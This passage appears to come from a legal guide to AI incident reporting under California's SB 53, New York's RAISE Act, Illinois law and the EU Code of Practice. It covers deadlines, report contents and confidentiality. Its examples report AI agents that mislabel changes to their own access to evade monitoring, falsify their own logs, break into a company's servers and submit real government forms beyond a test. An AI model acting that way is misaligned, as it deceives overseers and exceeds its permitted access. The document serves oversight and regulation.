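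### What starts the clock

California's deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". An event counts as a critical safety incident only if it meets one of the four legal tests, so a developer can argue that the deadline doesn't start until it has established every element of a test. Developers can't make that argument in New York and Illinois, where the deadline can start while they are still unsure.

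In the earlier example, a model falsely labels some of its changes as routine formatting. An engineer notices this on 1 June. On 3 June her team finds that the changes gave the model access to the servers that store its weights, which is enough for a reasonable belief that the deception test applies. The company then takes until 23 June to rule out a software fault as the source of the labels.

In New York and Illinois, the report is due on 6 June, 72 hours after the team's finding. If "discovering" in California's law means reaching a confirmed conclusion, the 15-day period there runs from 23 June to 8 July. The investigation would then delay the California deadline by 20 days without affecting the other two.

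The company might lose that argument. SB 53 does not require a developer to finish an investigation first, and a court could decide that a company discovers an incident when it learns the facts, even if nobody has yet compared them with the statute. The instruction to construe the act liberally supports that view. So does the provision that lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, which implies that the first report may be incomplete. The argument would be especially weak if the company had deliberately slowed its investigation.

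"Reasonable belief" is an objective standard that depends on what the facts would lead a reasonable person to believe, so managers cannot delay the reporting period by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. An investigation can still affect when the period starts if the first signs are too weak to support a belief. For example, a single false label might be a bug, and the period would not start until the team found a pattern.

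Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 72-hour period in Illinois matches New York's, but the triggers differ slightly. New York's text requires a report within 72 hours of a determination *or* of learning enough facts for a reasonable belief. The better reading is that the period starts at whichever comes first. A developer might claim that it can choose the later one, but that would make the reasonable-belief wording almost useless, because a company normally has grounds to believe something before it formally determines it. New York's text also doesn't specify who makes the determination, so a finding by an outside investigator might count.

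None of the three state acts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. An on-call engineer may understand what has happened days before the legal department hears about it. The cautious approach is to count the deadline from when any employee responsible for handling incidents has the relevant facts, and to record that time.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of *its model's involvement* in the incident. Under Article 73 of the European Union's *AI Act*, which covers high-risk systems, it starts when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident itself. A provider that reads about a power failure in the newspaper is aware of the incident, but the Code's reporting period does not start until the provider learns that its model played a part.

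While a provider is still investigating whether the attackers used its model or a competitor's, it can therefore argue that it is not yet aware of any involvement and delay its report under the Code. Once it knows that its model was involved, it can't wait for proof that the model caused the harm, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

### The 24-hour rule

The emergency rule has the same wording in all three states. If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to disclose the incident to an authority appropriate to the nature of the incident. That might be the local police if someone is planning an attack, or a public health agency if someone has released a pathogen. A threat to property alone does not trigger the rule.

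The rule has a serious gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four tests for one require that harm has already occurred. Only the deception test can be met before anyone is harmed. If thieves stole the weights of a model that can help make a nerve agent, and the developer learned that they planned to use the agent the next day, the theft would not yet be a critical safety incident because nobody had been hurt. None of the three acts would require the developer to warn anyone, though any responsible company would call the police anyway.

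The trigger for the 24-hour deadline is also oddly strict. In New York and Illinois, the ordinary 72-hour deadline starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but the 24-hour deadline starts only when the developer "discovers" the danger. As worded, the laws still give a developer 72 hours if it reasonably suspects that lives are at risk but has not confirmed it.

The authority must be appropriate based on the nature of the incident "and as required by law". A developer could argue that the last four words limit the rule to cases where another law already requires disclosure, but the rule would then add very little. They more plausibly mean that the developer must also follow any other legal requirements about whom to tell and how.

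The text leaves unclear whether a developer that has told the police must still report to Cal OES. The argument that it need not starts from the opening words of California's 15-day rule, "Subject to paragraph (2)". Paragraph (2), the 24-hour rule, has its own deadline and recipients and does not mention Cal OES, so it may replace the ordinary report in an emergency. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the Illinois bill, similarly says that the deadline under that state's rule moves to 24 hours and the disclosure goes to the appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency.

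The other reading is that the developer must both disclose the incident to the emergency authority and report it to Cal OES. The two paragraphs do not conflict, since a company can call the police on the first day and file with Cal OES on the fifteenth. "Subject to" may mean only that the 15-day period does not excuse waiting in an emergency. The ordinary duty covers "any" critical safety incident, and the statute uses "report" for filings with Cal OES but "disclose" for notice to the emergency authority. Cal OES must also review developers' reports and summarize them each year. If a call to the police replaced the report, the most dangerous incidents could be missing from that summary, because SB 53 does not require the police to pass anything on.

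The second reading is probably right, mainly because of how the first would affect the state's records. The case for it is even stronger in Illinois, where the act omits the words "subject to". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* states that the developer must "separately notify" the appropriate authority there. New York's text has the same opening words as California's, so the same doubt applies.

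A statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats gives a third version, in which the emergency report goes to the same two state bodies within 24 hours instead of 72, but this is not in the act. A developer that followed the statement might inform the Attorney General without calling the police department that could stop the attack.

This doubt is easy to resolve in practice. Within 24 hours, a developer should contact whoever can respond to the danger, and it should then file every ordinary report on time. Cal OES is arguably a public safety agency, so one early message to it might satisfy both rules for an emergency in California. Cal OES would be a poor choice of first contact for an emergency outside the state, such as one in Chicago.

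### A worked timeline

A developer in San Francisco has released a frontier model in all three states and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team establishes that thieves copied the model's weights over the weekend and used the copy to prepare a chemical attack in Chicago that has seriously injured two people. The team also establishes from the thieves' messages that they plan a second attack on Wednesday.

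The incident meets the weights test because unauthorized copying resulted in bodily injury. The planned attack makes the danger imminent. Under the Code, the theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and the injuries count as serious harm to health.

| Due | Rule | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | 24-hour rule in all three states | The Chicago police or another authority that can respond |
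| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | RAISE Act, 72 hours | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | SB 315, 72 hours | Illinois emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Saturday 6 March | Code of Practice, 5 days for stolen weights | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| Tuesday 16 March | SB 53, 15 days | Cal OES, unless the 24-hour disclosure replaces this report |
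| Tuesday 16 March | Code of Practice, 15 days for harm to health | Same as for the stolen weights; the earlier report can cover both |

Article 55 itself sets no fixed deadline. The state acts do not require the emergency authority to be in the state whose law applies, so one call to the Chicago police would plausibly satisfy all three 24-hour rules.

The periods in hours run from the hour of discovery, and the three acts make no exception for nights or weekends. If the team had made its discovery at 18:00 on a Friday, the New York and Illinois reports would have been due at 18:00 on Monday.

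Periods in days are less certain, because neither SB 53 nor Measure 9.3 of the Code specifies how to count them. Each jurisdiction's general rules on computing time apply instead, and a developer should ask its lawyers to confirm them in advance. The dates in the table follow a common convention of excluding the day of discovery and including the last day. Counting 1 March as day one would give Friday 5 March for the AI Office and Monday 15 March for Cal OES. The general rules may also move a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day, in this case from Saturday 6 March to Monday 8 March.

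The safest course is to assume the earliest date. Time zones are another reason not to wait until the last day. If the AI Office counts by Brussels time, Saturday 6 March ends at 15:00 in San Francisco.

Small changes in the facts would move some of these dates and not others:

- If the first attack had also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of the power grid, the report to the AI Office would be due on Wednesday 3 March.
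- If one of the injured people died on 5 March, the Code's 10-day period for deaths would end on 11 March, so the report due on 6 March would still come first.
- If the team knew only about the theft on Monday and learned of the injuries and the planned attack at 15:00 on Tuesday, the theft would become a critical safety incident on Tuesday. The emergency disclosure would then be due at 15:00 on Wednesday, the New York and Illinois reports at 15:00 on Friday, and the California report on Wednesday 17 March. The report to the AI Office would still be due on 6 March, since the Code covers the theft of weights without any injury.

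Read literally, the Code's 10-day period for reporting a death starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement, even if the victim dies later. If the victim died on 14 March, the period would have ended three days before the death, and the Code can't sensibly require a provider to report a death before it happens. The provider has already filed a report by then, so it should promptly add the death to that report.

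Nobody in this timeline has to tell the two injured people that a stolen AI model was involved. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify victims or the public, and the reporting sections of the New York and Illinois acts name only authorities as recipients. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so data breach laws, for example, may still apply. Anthropic contacted the organizations its models had entered in 2026, though SB 53 did not require it to.

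### Short and long deadlines

A short deadline lets an authority act while a danger continues. The authority might warn other developers about a flaw that thieves exploited, or tell hospitals what kind of attack to expect. Evidence is also easier to save early. The Code's recital on incident reporting says that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of an incident. The recital is about keeping records before anything goes wrong, but the risk of losing evidence also grows with each day after an incident.

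Faster reports are likely to be less accurate. In the first three days, a developer may not know how an agent escaped, what it reached or whether it was deceiving anyone. The people who have to write the report are often also trying to contain the incident. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its 2026 incidents after a longer analysis. Seventy-two hours would not have been enough to get the explanation right, and 15 days might not have been either.

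A short deadline can also lead companies to report weak suspicions to protect themselves. An office with few staff would then have to sort through events that turn out to be harmless. A company might object that an early report can commit it to a mistaken account, but all three acts reduce that risk. They ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

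The acts do not explain why legislators chose these deadlines. California's findings, unlike New York's, mention responding to incidents as well as monitoring them, yet California has the longer deadline. Its 24-hour rule partly makes up for this, but does not cover emergencies that threaten only property. A developer could therefore wait two weeks before telling Cal OES about an autonomous attack that was destroying billions of dollars of data.

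In Illinois, the stated reason was consistency with other states. Representative Daniel Didech said the bill's provisions "closely mirror" existing law in New York and California, according to WAND's *AI regulation*. That is true of the definitions and the 24-hour rule, but the two states' ordinary deadlines differ by 12 days, and Illinois followed New York. The House then passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

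The Code handles the tradeoff better than the state laws because it varies the deadline with the type of harm and requires less in the first report, leaving the full analysis of causes for later. It allows more time to report a death than a theft of model weights, so the deadlines don't simply follow severity. This makes sense if fast reports are meant to limit further damage. Stolen weights can spread within days and authorities can still do something about it, whereas the cause of a death may take longer to establish.

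From January 2027, California's longer deadline will matter less for developers that also operate in New York. They will have to write a report within 72 hours anyway, and California's reporting form must cover the same four items as New York's. They could still wait another 12 days to file in California, but they would gain little. The longer deadline still matters for incidents in 2026 and for any developer whose model has no connection with New York or Illinois.

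### Complying through a federal standard

Under SB 53, Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's own deadline. The federal document's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

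To use this route, a developer must first declare its intention to Cal OES. California then treats it as complying with the state's incident reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short of that standard, it has violated SB 53. A federal guideline that is voluntary elsewhere would therefore become binding in California on any company that had made the declaration. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

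SB 53 does not itself designate a federal standard, and none of the legal commentary cited here mentions a Cal OES regulation that does. Unless Cal OES has adopted one, the 15-day and 24-hour rules apply in full. The most obvious candidate for designation would be the federal executive order on frontier models. Crowell & Moring describes the order as a voluntary regime, but it could still qualify because the act allows a guidance document that merely states standards. It would need incident reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's.

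New York and Illinois have their own versions, with important differences:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designation | Cal OES may designate a standard | The office may designate a standard | The emergency management agency must designate at least one |
| What the route replaces | Incident reporting section | Incident reporting duty | The whole act |
| Extra condition | None | Developer sends the state a copy of each federal report at the same time | Federal standard must also require independent audits |

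Illinois requires its agency to designate a standard, but there may be no federal document that qualifies, and the act doesn't specify what happens in that case. New York's requirement for copies fills a gap in California's version. In California, if a federal agency received the reports and did not share them, Cal OES could be unaware of incidents at every company that had chosen to report federally.

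One federal standard might not satisfy the rules in all three states. A federal deadline of 10 days would be stricter than California's 15 days, but it would be hard to call substantially equivalent to the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A developer could then follow the federal rule in California but would still have to meet the shorter deadlines in the other two states.

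## Writing, filing and updating the report

A report to California can fit on half a page. In section 22757.13(a) of SB 53, the California Legislature told Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism that includes four items:

1. the date of the critical safety incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as one;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

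The reasons are the hardest item to write because they must connect the facts to one of the four legal tests. A report under the deception test, for example, should explain what the model did that was deceptive, which control it tried to get around, what task it was working on, and why the event shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not define "internal use". A company whose staff use its own model to write software is clearly using it internally. A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in probably counts too, although a developer could call it evaluation rather than use. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by describing the activity in its answer, such as "yes, during a test of hacking ability".

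The list does not include the model's name, the cause of the incident or the developer's response. Cal OES could add questions to its form, but SB 53 does not expressly require developers to answer them. The only regulations the act expressly authorizes Cal OES to adopt are those that designate a federal standard.

New York starts from the same four items. But section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements by rule if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The act gives "post-critical safety incident information" as an example, so the office could require a follow-up report on causes and repairs. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office that names three contacts for official inquiries, so officials will know whom to ask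 if a report lacks detail.

### The Cal OES portal

Developers and members of the public file reports through the same online portal, and both can do so confidentially. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page provides a link and a QR code for the portal.

The California Department of Technology has a separate form for suggestions about the law's definitions. This form is not for reporting incidents. The department may publish responses with the sender's name, and it set a 1 June 2026 cutoff for input it would review.

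Outsiders will often be unable to supply all four items. The moderator of the German wiki could have dated and described the agents' edits, but had no way of knowing whether a developer was using the agents internally. An incomplete report can still give Cal OES a lead.

### The longer European list

Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains nine items. Signatories must provide seven of them in the initial report and all nine by the final report.

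| Information | California and New York | Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it happened | Date of the incident | Initial report: start and end dates, or best estimates |
| What happened | Short and plain statement | Initial report: chain of events that led to the incident |
| Why it legally qualifies | Required | Not listed |
| Whether internal use was involved | Required | Not listed |
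| Harm, and who suffered it | Not listed separately | Initial report |
| Model involved | Not listed | Initial report |
| Material showing the model's involvement | Not listed | Initial report |
| What the developer has done or plans to do | Not listed | Initial report |
| What the developer recommends that authorities do | Not listed | Initial report |
| Root cause analysis | Not listed | Final report at the latest |
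| Related patterns found in monitoring, such as near misses | Not listed | Final report at the latest |

The root cause analysis has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. Few developers could do that properly within days.

Signatories report only "to the best of their knowledge", but if they don't yet have some of the information, they must say so in the report. They can write "we do not yet know how the intruder got the password", for example, but they can't leave the space blank. The amount of detail should match the severity of the incident.

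The Code does not require the provider to say which legal provision it is reporting under. This can leave outsiders unsure of a report's legal basis, as happened when the Commission confirmed that it had a report from OpenAI but did not identify the basis. A provider can avoid this confusion by stating whether it considers the report mandatory or voluntary.

A provider that has not signed the Code has much less guidance. Article 55 requires only "relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures. The Commission has a reporting template that can help. It published the template on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template comes in PDF and Word formats, according to MLex's *EU provides template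 for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

The law firm act legal remarks that one would expect the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that it has none. The filer should therefore state the report's stage in its title. Providers should also check that they are not using the separate template for high-risk systems, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes.

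### Updates and records

A developer that learns more after filing in California may send an amended report but does not have to, even if its first account turns out to be wrong. New York has the same rule, unless its office adds a follow-up requirement.

First explanations are often wrong, as Anthropic's was in July 2026. If SB 53 had required a report and Anthropic had given that explanation, Cal OES could have kept the wrong explanation on file indefinitely. A developer still has a reason to correct its report, because repeating an account it knows to be false could violate the ban on misleading statements.

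The Code makes updates compulsory. While a serious incident is unresolved, a signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one. It must send the final report no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved. If the initial report goes in on 6 March 2027 and the provider resolves the incident on 10 June, the schedule is:

- intermediate reports by 3 April, 1 May and 29 May, assuming the provider uses the full four weeks each time;
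- a final report by 9 August.

An incident counts as *resolved* once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. A theft of weights can therefore count as resolved even if the thieves still have a copy. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a slow investigation can delay the final report for months. The provider must keep sending intermediate reports until then, which gives it some incentive to finish.

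If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the provider may put them in one report, but the deadlines for the first incident still apply.

Signatories must keep the relevant information they gather for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. For an incident on 27 February 2027, a signatory must keep a 2026 log until at least 27 February 2032, and a final report dated 9 August 2027 until at least 9 August 2032.

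SB 53 does not require developers to retain incident records. Its five-year retention period covers only information that a developer redacts from documents it has to publish, such as its safety framework. A developer that deleted the transcripts of an incident a week after reporting it would not violate SB 53's reporting section, though other laws might require it to preserve evidence. But the developer would be unable to answer questions about its report. The most useful records to keep are the original logs, a note of when each responsible employee learned the main facts, and the reasons for any decision not to report.

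### The periodic summary of internal-use risk

Large frontier developers also use the Cal OES portal to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to Cal OES in writing. In New York, the office must agree to any other schedule.

The summary covers what could happen, and it is due even if nothing has gone wrong. An incident report describes something that has happened, and smaller frontier developers have to file one too. Neither can replace the other. In the earlier example of the model that hid changes to its own access, the developer could not wait and report the incident in its next summary, because the deadline for an incident report would probably pass first. The next summary should still cover any new assessment of the risk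 that the model evades monitoring.

The summaries may be more informative than incident reports about events that don't meet the legal tests. For example, if OpenAI reassessed the risk from internal use after the Hugging Face break-in, its next summary would have to reflect the new assessment. But SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessment, not a list of events, so a developer could report a higher risk without describing the incident that prompted the change.

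### Two reports on one theft

In the earlier timeline, the developer discovered the theft of the weights and the chemical attack in Chicago on Monday 1 March 2027. Suppose that by 4 March it also knows that the intruder used a contractor's account and that the police prevented the planned second attack. It does not know how the intruder got the password or which parts of the attack relied on the model's advice.

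A minimal California report might read:

1. *Date:* 27 February 2027.
2. *Reasons:* Unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights resulted in bodily injury.
3. *Statement:* An intruder copied the complete weights of one of our frontier models. The thieves used the copy to prepare a chemical attack in Chicago that injured two people.
4. *Internal use:* No.

An initial report to the AI Office might read:

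1. *Dates:* The copying began and ended on 27 February 2027. The attack took place on 28 February. The incident is continuing, because the thieves may have shared the weights.
2. *Harm and victims:* Two people in Chicago suffered serious injuries. We know of no victims in the EU.
3. *Chain of events:* An intruder logged in with a contractor's account, reached a storage server and copied the weights. The thieves' messages indicate that they used the copy to prepare the attack. We do not yet know how the intruder got the password.
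4. *Model:* M-7, the version we released in January 2027. The thieves can run their copy without our safety filters.
5. *Material available:* Login records, the server's transfer logs and the thieves' messages. We have no record of the copied model's answers.
6. *Response:* We closed the account, moved the weights to another server and alerted the Chicago police on 1 March.
7. *Recommendation:* Warn other providers that use the same contractor.

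*Not yet available:* root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring.

The report covers all four items, and an official in California could tell what kind of incident this was and count it in the state's statistics. But the official could not tell which model the thieves had, whether the intruder could still get in, or what evidence connected the theft to the injuries. The official also would not know that other companies using the same contractor might be in danger.

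The AI Office could act on that danger the same day. Its officials would still not know the root cause, how many copies exist or whether the developer had missed earlier warnings. They also would not know how much the model had contributed to the attack, and might not find out until the police finish their investigation.

Neither report shows whether the developer filed on time, because neither list includes the date the deadline started to run. The developer should add a sentence to both: "Our security team established the theft and its link to the attack at 09:00 on 1 March." Since SB 53 does not limit the report to the four items, the developer could also send California most of the facts it gives the AI Office.

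### Common faults

One fault is to state a legal conclusion without facts. Writers can easily find it by crossing out every phrase that comes from the statute. If a report states only that "a frontier model used deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, demonstrating materially increased catastrophic risk", nothing is left after this. The writer should add what the model did, such as labeling a change to its own access rights as routine formatting.

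Companies may write this way because they fear admitting fault, despite the EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of fault. act legal compares this assurance to the rule that EU data breach notices do not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the assurance will hold in practice. A company can protect itself without leaving out facts by separating what it knows from what it suspects.

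A report should name the model version involved, not just refer to "our models" or "an AI agent", and state whether that version was available to the public and which safeguards were on. The Hugging Face test, for example, involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and officials would need to know which one did what to judge whether the public might face the same danger. If the developer hasn't worked out which model was responsible, it should list the candidates.

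A long delay between the event and its discovery also needs an explanation. A report may give two dates months apart with no account of the time between them, or it may omit the discovery date. The delay doesn't prove that the developer hid anything. Anthropic, for example, could have explained that it discovered the January 2026 incident late because of a gap in its first search. An official would then know that the search method needed checking and that there might be other incidents.

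The hardest fault to spot is a claim more certain than the investigation yet supports. Readers should be suspicious of an early report that gives a definite cause but lists no evidence or open questions. "The model believed it was in a simulation" presents an inference as a fact, whereas "the model's written reasoning repeatedly described a simulation" is something an investigator can check. "We found no other incidents" means little unless the developer explains which records it searched and what it searched for. Since agents can falsify their own logs, as some of OpenAI's did, a developer that relies on such logs should also state whether anyone compared them with records the agents could not alter.

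## Confidentiality and public summaries

SB 53 initially requires Cal OES only to review the reports it receives from developers. Officials may also review reports from members of the public, but they don't have to. If the moderator of the German wiki and OpenAI had both reported the agents' edits, Cal OES would have had to review only OpenAI's report.

SB 53 does not define "review" or set a deadline for it. The law also does not require Cal OES to reply to the developer, investigate the incident or record a conclusion. Cal OES publishes its information about the law on the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which suggests that staff who deal with cyberattacks will read the reports. They would be well placed to assess a theft of model weights, but would need help from another agency to assess a report about a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

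### Who else may see a report

Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, but neither has to, however serious the report is. Before passing one on, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

In the earlier example, an intruder used a contractor's account to steal a model's weights. Other developers that use the same contractor may be in danger, but the list of recipients does not include them, other states, foreign authorities such as the AI Office, or the victims. Cal OES could send the report to a federal agency and ask it to warn the other companies. Cal OES could probably also warn them itself without handing over the report, since the act does not restrict general warnings or advice.

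Cal OES must limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. This rule appears next to the one on developers' periodic risk summaries and was probably written for those summaries. But its wording also fits an incident report in which the developer has answered yes to the question about internal use, so Cal OES would be wise to restrict access to both. The provision that allows reports to be passed on doesn't mention the periodic summaries.

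The federal government is also developing a channel for incident reports. In October 2026, a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report any incident with one of their models at once. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. If that process works, federal officials may hear about an incident from the developer before California passes on any information.

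### Sorting reports

In their study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues stress how California sorts information about incidents. They also recommend ensuring that the government receives enough information on serious incidents and strengthening the state's capacity to evaluate AI systems. They describe the law as one under which the state trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. On that view, officials should verify the incident reports they receive as well as read and file them.

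The study could have some influence on Cal OES, because one of its writers, Michael Chen, now works there. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, which must file reports under the law. Both worked on the study before taking these jobs.

SB 53 suggests a workable order for handling incident reports. An official should first ask whether the danger is continuing, since a report can arrive 15 days after discovery and, in the case of a theft, the thieves may still be active. If it is, the official should find an agency that can act and send it the information it needs, which may be much less than the full report. The official can then check the developer's claims and, last, decide what to include in the annual summary, since no one's immediate safety depends on it.

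### The public records exemption

The California Public Records Act requires state and local agencies to give their records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted by developers or the public, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models, and reports from covered employees.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify a law that limits access to official records. The Legislature did so in section 6 of SB 53, stating that releasing details from critical safety incident reports "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". For example, a report might describe a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, or reveal to a thief that the police are watching a particular server.

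This reason does not justify the whole exemption. It fits a report filed while the danger continues, but the exemption has no end date, so a report stays exempt after the developer has fixed the flaw. The exemption also covers every part of a report, including parts that could not help an attacker, such as the date. Hugging Face's own conduct shows that a company can safely publish details later that would have been reckless to publish during the attack. Its investigators' published account of the July break-in identified two flaws in the company's software for processing datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

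SB 53 exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act, but such exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold a record without forbidding it to release one. Cal OES could therefore still describe an incident publicly, subject to other laws such as those on trade secrets. The exemption also covers only the reports, not every record about them. For example, a journalist could ask for a log of how many reports Cal OES received each month. Cal OES might refuse on other grounds, but it would be hard to argue that a monthly total is itself an incident report.

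SB 53 exempts reports only from the California Public Records Act. Copies sent to the federal government or the state Legislature fall under those bodies' own records-access laws. Exceptions in those laws might protect the reports, but SB 53 does not guarantee this. CalMatters (2025) points out that even the versions sent to the Legislature and the Governor may be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets.

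### New York and the EU

The general exceptions in New York's Freedom of Information Law would protect much of an incident report. They let agencies withhold trade secrets if disclosure would substantially harm a company's competitive position, and records whose disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety or would weaken the security of computer systems.

Article 55(3) of the EU AI Act applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to information that providers supply. The Commission and national authorities must protect trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security. They may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings, so the AI Office could alert other providers to the compromised contractor.

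Anyone can request a Commission document under the EU's general rules on public access. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. California's exemption for incident reports has no such override. A journalist seeking a report therefore has almost no argument for disclosure in California, but could argue public interest in the EU, though that might not succeed.

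Confidentiality has not stopped the Commission from confirming that a report exists. Its spokesperson did so for OpenAI in 2026 without releasing the contents.

### The annual summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a report each year with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous one. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary goes to the Legislature and the Governor. (The Attorney General must produce a separate one about reports from covered employees.)

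The state's register of agency reports lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 and another every January through 2038. The register entry, the California Office of Emergency Services' (Cal OES) *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none as filed. SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", so Cal OES has considerable freedom to decide what the first summary looks like.

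In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee described amendments to SB 53 that directed the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of all critical incident and whistleblower reports. The final law requires Cal OES only to "produce" a summary and send it to elected officials. The change may have little effect on public access, because the exemption from the Public Records Act doesn't cover the summary and the state's register has a column for a link to it.

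The change from all reports to reviewed incidents matters more. Cal OES can omit a report from a member of the public if it never reviewed that report. If a developer's report arrives in December and officials review it in January, it may not appear until the following year's summary. And because the summary covers critical safety incidents, Cal OES could leave out any event it decides does not meet the legal definition. It said in August that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, so the 2026 summary may omit the year's best-known AI incident.

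A first summary that listed no incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing reportable happened in 2026, that developers missed or concealed incidents, or that Cal OES interpreted the definition of a critical safety incident narrowly. The office could reduce this doubt by stating how many reports it received, how many it reviewed and how many it judged to fall outside the definition.

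New York's first summary is due in 2028, a year after its reporting duty begins.

### Why anonymity is hard with few developers

Suppose there are six large frontier developers and Cal OES reviewed two incidents in a year, each at a different developer. The summary gives only the total. An outsider who knows nothing else would put the chance that any particular developer had an incident at one in three.

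Suppose a public summary says that one incident, in March, involved stolen model weights and injured two people. If newspapers reported a break-in at only one AI company that month, readers could identify the developer even though the summary doesn't name it. They could also identify it from a lawsuit or a victim's statement. Leaving out the month might not prevent this, because a theft of weights that leads to injuries is unlikely to happen at two companies in one year.

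The second incident is easier to trace once the first developer is known. If three other companies have said publicly that they filed no reports, only two possible developers remain. The developer in the first incident can rule itself out of the second without press coverage, so competitors will often learn more from a summary than the public does.

Removing both the date and the type of harm leaves only the sentence "Cal OES reviewed two critical safety incidents." This usefully shows that developers are using the system, but it doesn't help anyone prevent another incident.

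The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took a different approach when it tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would supply information useful for an attack. It named all four but did not identify individual platforms in its detailed findings, and it withheld the prompts its investigators used, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO could do this because all four had supplied usable information, so the main finding was equally true of each. Cal OES will usually be describing an incident at only one company. If it named all six developers in the example, the four with no incident would also come under suspicion.

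### Ways to write the summary

Cal OES could protect developers' identities in several ways. The table applies each to the two incidents in the example.

| Method | What the summary would contain | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges | "One to five incidents"; "losses under $100 million" | A range that starts at zero would hide whether anyone reported at all |
| Broad categories | "One incident caused physical harm and one did not" | Each category still contains one case |
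| Delay | The total now, details two years later | Readers can still match old details with old news |
| Minimum number of cases | No details until a category has at least five cases | At two incidents a year, no category could reach five before the third year |

Ranges work better for dates and losses than for the number of incidents. The total alone rarely identifies anyone, and an exact figure lets readers compare one year with the next.

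Even if Cal OES withholds counts below a minimum number, readers may be able to work them out from the other figures. Suppose a summary reports seven incidents in total, six of which caused physical harm, but withholds the number of deception incidents because it is too small. If those are the only two categories, a reader can subtract six from seven to find that there was one deception incident. To prevent this, Cal OES would also have to withhold either the number of physical harm incidents or the total.

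Delaying publication of the details is the best way to protect an unfixed flaw or an open investigation, although it does little to preserve anonymity. Because the summary is annual, Cal OES could publish the incident total on time and add the details in a later edition. The act requires Cal OES to cover newly reviewed incidents but doesn't prohibit it from returning to earlier ones.

Another risk is that readers could combine summaries from different states. If California's summary gave the type of harm and New York's gave the month, reading them together could undo both states' precautions. The offices should agree on common categories before New York publishes its first summary in 2028.

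Cal OES could also publish lessons without identifying the incidents behind them. Hoefer describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The episode was almost certainly not a critical safety incident, but it shows why every developer should check what an agent does when its test page fails to load. Cal OES could share that lesson without giving the company's name, the date or the number of applications.

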